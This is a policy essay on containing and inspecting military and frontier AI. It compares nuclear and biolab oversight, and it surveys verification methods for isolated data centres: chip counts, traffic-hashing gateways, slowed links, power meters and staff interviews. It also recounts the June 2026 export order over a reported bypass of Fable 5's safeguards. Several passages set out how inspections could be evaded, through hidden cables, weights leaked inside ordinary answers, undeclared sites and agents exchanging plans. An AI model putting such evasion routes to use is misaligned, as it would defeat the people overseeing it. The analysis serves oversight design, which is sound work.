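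The CDC's power covered only listed agents. The new coronavirus was not on the list, so the institute kept researching it throughout. That was fortunate in early 2020, but it also means a new danger can fall outside this kind of control until someone lists it.

The halt was also politically awkward. Four members of Congress from Maryland who had supported the laboratory announced its full reopening, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020). They said it was a relief to have the laboratory working during the pandemic and urged the government to release its funding, which was under a separate hold.

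The inspectors also needed the laboratory's cooperation. The emails show that before entering the containment areas, the inspectors had to obtain security clearances, complete the laboratory's training and meet its health requirements. A mix-up over names complicated the clearances for one visit, and base security reviewed photographs before the CDC received them. Some of these precautions protect the inspectors, but a laboratory could use any of them to delay an inspection.

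### Precise limits and the power to stop

| | Nuclear weapons | Fort Detrick |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Limits on the probability of detonation | Registration, with standards for procedures, training and equipment |
| Main evidence | Design arguments, tests and simulations | Site visits, records, interviews and inventories |
| Main checkers | Weapons laboratories and the armed forces | CDC inspectors |
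| Who can withhold approval | Bodies within the departments that run the programme | A civilian agency with no part in the Army's research |

Nuclear weapon safety is checked more independently than the table suggests. The Energy Department's nuclear agency designs and builds the weapons, the Pentagon keeps them for most of their lives, and both are responsible for safety. Sandia National Laboratories describes assessors who have separate funding and management and who review a weapon from design to dismantlement. But all these people work within the nuclear weapons establishment. The CDC is more independent of the Army, although both ultimately answer to the president.

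A numerical limit makes it possible to show that a design is inadequate, even if nothing has gone wrong. But it doesn't force anyone to replace the design, which is why much of the stockpile still lacked the new features 22 years after Walske's letter. The CDC had no comparable number and took 14 months after the flood to act. Once it did, the Army had to satisfy an outsider before each stage of reopening. The F-35A dispute, by contrast, ended with an agreement between two military offices.

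Two cases are too few to show which approach is better, and no US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. For AI, though, a government could create an outside inspector much sooner than it could set a credible numerical limit. NSPM-11 leaves the drafting of test methods for military AI largely to the organisations that will use the systems, which is closer to the nuclear arrangement but without the numerical limits. An AI inspector would also lack the CDC's experience. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2019 SA Grams* (2019), the programme issued 194 final inspection reports in 2018, so its inspectors could compare one laboratory with many others. An AI inspector would have far fewer classified sites to compare, and those sites differ more from one another.

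### What does not carry over to AI

Engineers can argue for a figure of one in a million because they have an accepted account of how a warhead fails. No such account exists for a language model, and nobody can derive from its weights how often it will pick the wrong target or list the conditions that would make it do so. Testing is a poor substitute, since supporting a figure of one in a million would again take about three million runs, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

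Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is also much harder to justify. Two AI checkers may share training data, and the calculation holds only if their failures are almost uncorrelated. Unlike a fire, an enemy searches for the weakest layer, and a capable model that keeps trying to finish its task might too.

Commercial AI models would fail several of the Air Force's software rules. Checkers must be able to understand the source code, and developers may not use commercial software unless they have fully reviewed its code. Nobody can review a model's billions of weights in that way. The rules also ban programs that modify their own instructions. A model with fixed weights might pass, but one that keeps learning in the field would violate the intent of the ban. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that testing can't cover every possible state even in ordinary software, so safety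 has to come from the design.

Bit-for-bit comparison only partly works for AI models. A digital fingerprint can show whether anyone has altered a model since the tests, but rebuilding the model from its source would mean repeating the whole training run, which would be enormously expensive and might not produce the same weights.

The principles behind strong and weak links are more useful because they don't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. A targeting model could recommend a strike without having access to the code that releases the weapon, so no output, however wrong or persuasive, could replace a person's action. Hardware could also erase the keys that decrypt a model's weights if somebody opened the machine, making a stolen copy useless before the last barrier failed.

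Copying also makes AI models harder to inventory than warheads or germs. Officials can count warheads, and CDC inspectors planned to check the laboratory's stock of certain agents during their March 2019 visit. Germs multiply too, but only in a host or a laboratory culture. Someone can copy a model in hours and leave the original in place, so an inventory at the original site would show nothing missing. Software can also copy itself, as agent.btz did. Suspending one site's registration would not affect copies elsewhere, so inspectors would need to license and track the models as well as the buildings, whatever law gave a government control of an AI programme.

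A limit for each use would also work differently for software, because one model can be used millions of times a day. If a model gave one dangerous answer per million questions, and the three million people with access to GenAI.mil each asked it ten questions a day, it would give about 30 dangerous answers a day.

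## Proposals for verifying that AI data centres are isolated

CDC inspectors could judge the Army's germ laboratory because they could examine it in person. No outside body is known to have comparable access to military AI sites, and even a visitor who got in could not tell by looking whether one of the computers had a hidden link to the internet.

Researchers have designed ways to check AI data centres, mostly for a possible treaty between the United States and China that would limit AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI this way, but that much of the equipment did not yet exist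 or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculated how slow the links between groups of chips would have to be to stop them from training a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presented a design for a gateway that commits a site to a record of everything it sends and receives.

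These proposals are about undeclared computing, not the isolation of military systems, but an inspector could use most of the methods to look for unauthorised connections. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the site.

| Method | What it can show | What the inspector learns | Stage of development | Who must trust what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The declared chips are in place | Size and layout of the site | Usable now | Inspector: the records of chips made and sold |
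| Tracing cables | No unauthorised cable was in place that day | Network layout | Usable now | Inspector: that no other kind of link exists |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened or moved equipment | Activity in view of the camera | Long used in nuclear inspections | Both: that the devices do only what they should |
| Recorded link | Traffic matches the records the operator later produces | Digital fingerprints and test results | Design and software simulation | Both: that nobody has bypassed the gateway |
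| Slowed link | Groups of chips can't exchange data quickly | Very little | Under two years away, by a 2024 estimate | Inspector: that nobody has bypassed the limit |
| Re-running past work | The declared work gave the declared results | A pass or fail, if the facility is secure | Small pilots | Both: the computers that repeat the work |
| Interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Whatever staff reveal | Usable now | Inspector: that staff dare to speak |

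### Chips, cables and seals

Inspectors would start with the operator's declaration of how many AI chips it has and where they are, then check a random sample against records that track each chip from the factory to its destruction. This matters for isolation because a missing chip could be running a copy of the model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in.

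Inspectors would then trace the cables from each rack and compare them with the network plan. They could miss a hidden room in a finished building, so Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the design of data centres during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear plants.

Staff could plug in a cable as soon as the inspectors left. A seal over an unused socket wouldn't stop them, but they would have to explain the broken seal at the next visit, and cameras could show who broke it.

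The operator of a secret data centre would see an inspector's camera as a possible spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices and take a random sample apart. They also address the fear that declaring sites would give a rival a list of targets, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This precedent is a fair answer about locations, but it is less reassuring about revealing the inside of a site, since a plan of a military network would be useful to a saboteur.

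### How many halls to inspect

Suppose a programme has 100 computer halls, five of which have a hidden link to the outside. Inspectors pick 20 halls at random, and every visit detects a link if there is one. The chance that they miss all five is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32%, so they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one.

| Halls visited | One linked hall | Five linked halls | Five linked halls, if each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a link |
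|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 41% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Random visits are much better at catching widespread cheating than at finding a single link, but a single link is enough to end a site's isolation. It would be safer to inspect every hall once, seal it and use random visits to check the seals. If the five links stay in place, a second, separate round of 20 visits raises the chance of finding at least one to about 90%. The operator must not learn in advance which halls the inspectors have chosen, because unplugging a cable takes seconds.

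Governments may not base the number of inspections on calculation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

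### Recording the traffic

Most AI sites need some connection to the people who use them, so an inspector has to know what passes through it. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would work as follows:

1. All traffic in and out of the site passes through the gateway, which reduces each batch of data to a digital fingerprint, or hash.
2. The gateway sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator stores the data.
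3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data.

The operator can't invent an innocent record afterwards, because it wouldn't match the hash. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device has no processor that both sides must trust.

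Sampling records is much easier than visiting buildings. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks a random sample of *k* records, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in 1,000, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance, however much traffic the site handles.

The researchers have simulated the device in software at about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built hardware that does part of the job at the higher speed. A larger difficulty is that the gateway can verify only its own link, so inspectors would still have to check the building for others. Some information could also leak out hidden in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, a one-terabyte model could be leaked this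 way in under three days. A site that also capped its outgoing data, as Security Level 5 requires, would leak far more slowly.

### Slowing the links between chips

An inspector can limit the work while learning much less about it by slowing the connections between groups of chips. This hinders training more than answering questions. Training a large model usually involves many groups, each working on different text, that must repeatedly combine the changes they have calculated for all the model's weights. A group that only answers questions needs to send and receive little more than text.

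Scher and Thiergart based their calculation on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and on groups of 128 chips. At two bytes a weight, each group would have to send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds during training, or 131 gigabytes a second. Answering questions would need at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer training methods might reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which would be enough for text answers but would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

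*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version with an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects to the whole approach, because researchers at DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's limit already allows for a much larger saving, so that result alone doesn't make it ineffective. But a 100-fold reduction beyond what they assume would bring the traffic down to about 131 kilobytes a second, almost within the limit.

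The limit is also inconvenient because loading the Llama model through such a link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch those periods closely, since somebody could use the fast connection to copy the weights out.

In a military programme, slow links would hinder theft and joint training but do little to stop AI systems from influencing one another, since even 1 megabit a second is more than enough for two AI agents to exchange plans.

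### Re-running past work

An inspector could check a training run by picking a random stretch between one saved copy of the model and the next, and repeating it on separate computers. If the results roughly match, the operator probably did what it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that this test needs further checks, because an operator might fabricate records that pass it. In their design, the inspector supplies and secures the separate computers, while the operator controls the building and lets out only a short verdict.

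Power meters can help inspectors detect undeclared computing, which re-running the declared work cannot reveal. If the chips used more electricity than the declared work needs, something else was probably running. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the estimated upper limit on hidden computing fell by more than two-thirds once the inspector could also re-run the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. The evidence for whole data centres is weaker, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relied on synthetic data. Power readings are also only indirect evidence of isolation. They might reveal that someone had used a hidden link to run the model all day, but they would not reveal three questions sent over the same link.

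AI chips could in principle report their own activity, which would give the clearest view. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Some of this equipment is now under construction. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot that records traffic and re-runs work on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its failures and successes. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and a rack is much smaller than a data centre. Verifying classified work also faces a political obstacle, because a rival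 would have to supply the computers that repeat the calculations of a targeting model, for example.

### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder for an employer to silence them. Inspectors would ask only agreed questions, to protect unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so many people would have to stay silent to keep a training run on that scale secret.

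A secret cable might require only two people, one to install it and one to use it. Military staff have also passed security vetting and face severe penalties for disclosure. Interviews with staff are therefore more likely to uncover a large hidden project than a small breach of isolation. They may become less useful even for large projects as AI takes over more of the work.

### The site nobody declared

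All these methods fail if the operator keeps a second site secret. Inspectors could confirm that every declared hall is isolated while another copy of the model runs at the secret site with access to outside networks.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by their distinctive cooling equipment. One image-recognition program found every such site in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government is actively hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

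Sales records leave gaps too. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Most of these proposals are about training, which takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would start monitoring at 16 H100s. That threshold would formally cover a site with 25 H100s, but satellites can reliably find only sites hundreds of times larger than the threshold.

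Baker and colleagues point out that a government that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a link at a declared site, but the chance of anyone finding a secret site is at most 10%, the inspection system as a whole has at most about a 10% chance of catching a government that cheats.

Intelligence agencies can raise the second figure because they can recruit staff, intercept communications and track purchases of specialised equipment without the operator's permission. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which a satellite would miss. Few companies know how to build one, so a spy or whistleblower at one of them might reveal it. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing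 the source, and other countries then have to take its word. A treaty could let inspectors confirm such tips themselves by allowing challenge inspections, in which they demand access to a suspect site.

### Whether rivals would accept inspectors

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear treaties show rivals can agree on inspections. Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that no instrument can detect in this way whether an AI model is dangerous. But isolation should be easier to verify than a model's behaviour, because inspectors can look for a cable running out of a building.

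One proposal is to monitor computing power only in military AI, which would spare civilian research. However, states would probably resist inspection of military AI most strongly, and the same chips can do both military and civilian work. Fujimoto and Benz see reasons for pessimism in earlier treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military ends, and New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and that rivals could start by sharing information without agreeing to limits.

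In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely mainly on the threat of sabotage. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing in advance how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some transparency into them.

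Isolation would complicate this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from theft, but a site that is hard to steal from over a network is usually also hard to sabotage that way. If every major power isolated its sites well, the main remaining threat would be physical attack, which is far more dangerous. Deterrence also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. A state that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance might attack it, so verification would be valuable even to governments that do not trust treaties.

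Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem of verification. Access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, and restricting it leaves more doubt. A state that expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring. That expectation might also lead it to bet that it could protect its data centres from sabotage, in which case deterrence would fail too. Daley considers advance warning of large training runs more plausible than a cap on them, because warning would let both sides keep developing AI.

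Official talks are at an early stage. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had not issued a parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China had not yet said whether it would accept. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* described both countries as moving forward with the dialogue and an emergency channel.

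An alert system relies on each government to report its own accidents, which requires far less access than letting foreigners trace cables on a military base. Researchers from the two countries and elsewhere are preparing for more extensive verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine several approaches but conclude that finding acceptable ones will take further research and testing. Verification seems much more likely to start in civilian data centres than in classified ones.

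### When the outsider is a legislature

A parliament or an inspector general could use many of the same methods to check a programme run by their own government. Several of the hardest problems become easier in this case because the inspector can hold a security clearance, see the network plan and read the records directly, which reduces the need for equipment that keeps secrets from the person checking. An inspector general could have staff trace the cables in all 100 halls without waiting for any new device.

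Because a legislature approves military spending, it can also look for secret sites in a way that a foreign rival can't. It can demand a list of every AI chip the armed forces have bought and compare it with the inspectors' count. This won't reveal chips that contractors own unless the law requires contractors to declare them too.

Domestic inspectors may depend on the people they inspect. The executive generally controls clearances and access to bases. In the United States, the defense secretary can block an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. Intelligence agencies would look for a rival's hidden sites, but they work for the executive and are unlikely to search for its own. Whistleblowers therefore matter more in domestic verification than under a treaty, and they need a way to reach the legislature without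 going through their commanders.

The hashes from a recording gateway could be especially useful here because they contain no readable data, so a court or audit office could store them without being cleared to see the original records. If a dispute arose about whether a targeting model had received material from a forbidden source, a cleared investigator could demand those records and check them against the hashes. The programme could still refuse to produce the records, but if it had altered them, they would no longer match the hashes.

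## How a government can take control: the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government needs legal power over an AI company before it can isolate the company's research or send in inspectors. In June 2026 the United States used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. The order cut off the models' users but did not isolate the models themselves. Most of the government's other powers have a similar limit.

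### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with and without its full safeguards against hacking, on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

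The bar covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the failure made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response.

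Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the failure as narrow and the software flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. If so, the failure gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government published no evidence.

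On June 26 Lutnick let selected organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless requests more often. It also agreed to look for security risks, help to develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

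Lutnick's letter had cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Foreigners regained access, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to address that concern. The ban on foreigners seems to have served mainly to pressure the company.

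### Whether answering a question is an export

If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, export law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. It has often used such letters to block sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but a ban on all foreign nationals worldwide was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

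The letter relied on both a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The regulation covers specific countries, so it is a poor basis for barring a hospital in Britain from using the models.

It is also doubtful that a company exports a model when the model answers a foreigner's question, because the user sees only the answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

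The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the rules on transfers to foreigners inside the United States already exempt the machine-readable form of software, even though engineers can recover the source code from it with a lot of work. The analogy is reasonable, but weaker if distillation is much easier than recovering source code.

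Rozenshtein thinks the government has a stronger case if it controls only the weights, which are plainly a technology. That would not affect ordinary users, but it could bar foreign employees, including some who are needed to fix the model, from working on it. This narrower control would also be closer to isolation, since it would limit who can access the weights.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department lifted the order a week later.

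### What other powers can compel

| Power | What it can compel | Could it isolate a research programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Keeping technology from foreigners | In part: it can exclude foreign staff, but Americans can carry on using connected machines |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders | Doubtful |
| Secrecy order | Silence about an invention in a patent application | No |
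| Classification of a whole field | Clearances and approved sites for everyone in the field | Yes, but AI would need a new law |
| Procurement terms | Whatever the supplier agrees to | Yes, for work under the contract |
| Ownership | Whatever the law lets an owner order | Yes, for everything the company holds |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing power. The Pentagon would probably have relied on this law if Hegseth had carried out his February threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. But the rules for such orders let a company refuse if it doesn't sell the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. The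 Act is better suited to increasing supply than to making a company stop its research or cut its network connections.

Secrecy orders come from a 1951 law on patents. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can forbid the applicant to disclose it. In 1978 the NSA obtained such an order against a cipher device invented by a professor in Wisconsin, then backed down within months after public protest. A company can usually avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and they restrict disclosure without requiring anyone to shut down a computer.

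Nuclear research offers the most complete precedent for state control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. The Act also gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear materials and the plants that made them. A similar law for AI could require every laboratory above a certain size to use cleared staff and isolated sites, but the field would be hard to define because the same methods produce targeting models and homework assistants. The nuclear law was also hard to enforce. In 1979 the government stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

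The Pentagon can isolate AI work without a new law by paying a company to do it in an enclave with cleared staff. The company can refuse, and its commercial research stays outside the contract. Government contracts and ownership also make secrecy easier, because the classification order that President Obama signed in 2009 let officials classify only information that the government owned, controlled or had paid someone to produce. Research that a company funds itself doesn't normally qualify, unless it falls under a special law such as the one on nuclear weapons.

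### Voluntary review and the cryptography findings

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

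The June 12 letter imposed a licence anyway, under a different law. This must have changed how other companies viewed voluntary requests, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to agree to one. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers after officials asked it to (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

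Cooperation has since extended from models to research findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

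These measures contain the findings much as a classified programme would, but each company decides who may see its work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause such research, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. It also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause.

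VandeHei considered the arrangement sensible, and it gave the government time to prepare guidance on replacing the vulnerable encryption. But outsiders cannot tell what the NSA asked for, whether the companies complied, or why the NSA held back a model.

### The first weeks of a takeover

Suppose Congress passes a law putting a leading AI company under government control, and officials arrive on a Friday evening to isolate its most capable model.

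Officials would start by securing the model's weights. If the company had never published them, its customers would have no copies, because they send questions to servers run by the company or a cloud provider. That makes a closed model much easier to take over than one that anyone can download. But Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres presumably hold copies. Researchers also keep earlier versions, compressed versions and versions trained for experiments. Any of these could be dangerous, so the isolation would fail if officials secured the main copy but missed a compressed one on a test server.

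The officials would then have to decide who could keep working. If the company had 1,500 technical staff, 150 of them already cleared, and the government cleared another 25 a week, only 350 people could work on the model after two months, less than a quarter of the team. Those excluded might include the only people who understood a particular safeguard. Lutnick's first letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models while the company was trying to fix Fable 5, and he exempted them for Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

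Staff who lost their jobs in a takeover would take their knowledge with them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. A takeover would give them a much stronger reason to leave. RAND found that valuable research methods can leak through a brief conversation, which suggests that a rival could gain a lot from these researchers without stealing any weights.

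The company's contracts would still connect it to outside users. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's defensive security programme in June. Customers also build models into their own software, which may automatically send requests or switch to the latest version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search for such connections, including those through other suppliers. Cutting them all at once would enforce the isolation but might disable a hospital's software. Leaving some open for a month would let anyone with a stolen password keep using the model during that time.

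A sudden shutdown would also stop defensive work. Mythos had found 23,019 software problems, 6,202 of them serious, according to InfoQ (2026). An organisation halfway through repairing its systems would lose access to Mythos, while attackers would still have their own tools.

A government that seized the servers could also obtain a month of private questions from companies, lawyers and foreign officials, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Unless the law required the government to seal or delete this data, an operation meant to contain a model would give an intelligence agency a large new source of information.

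The building would probably not be ready. Without the shielding and special chips in the SL5 draft, isolation in the first weeks would mean little more than disconnecting cables and guarding doors. Officials could reduce the danger by preparing before they needed to take control. They could require companies to keep a list of every copy of their most capable models, get a core team security clearance and agree on how to shut down services in stages. They could also let uncleared specialists work under escort.

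### Public ownership

Some of the pressure for public ownership has little to do with containment. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have discussed taking stakes or sharing profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without payment. He argues that a few untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction and that the issue is sovereignty.

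Government ownership would help with containment in some ways. The state could pause a dangerous project without worrying about shareholders and pay for isolated sites that no company could justify to its investors. It could also stop American laboratories from racing one another, though it could not stop foreign laboratories from racing.

Ackerman's method has a serious legal problem. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Defense Production Act lets the president direct orders and resources, not confiscate companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him the power. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so lawfully buying half of that company alone would cost about $480 billion.

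R Street argues that any form of public ownership would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technical ideas deserve support. It recommends taxes or general regulation instead. Losing competition would affect safety as well as growth, because rival companies can test one another's claims. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A single state programme would have fewer outsiders looking for faults. If it built everything on one base model, it would also have more common-cause failures.

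A partial government stake in the company may be the worst arrangement for containment. The government would profit from the model's sales, so it would have less reason to withdraw the model if it were dangerous. A minority stake also might not give the government the power to isolate the model.

### How secrecy removes objectors

The June order met opposition quickly because people knew about it. Anthropic announced it the same evening, although such letters are normally private, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Four members of the House then sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what his evidence was, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide to restore access. The customer's lawsuit followed within the week. By contrast, the talks about cryptography stayed secret for months, so nobody outside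 them could object.

A classified programme would lose critics, starting with foreign staff and anyone who refused a clearance or failed to get one. Those who stayed could face prison for telling a journalist about their concerns. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Maven programme, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff on a secret project couldn't organise a campaign like that. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and it never reached President Truman.

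People with clearance can still criticise a secret programme, and their arguments may be better because they know the facts. But they have to persuade their own superiors, whose careers may depend on the programme.

### Enforcing containment against the state

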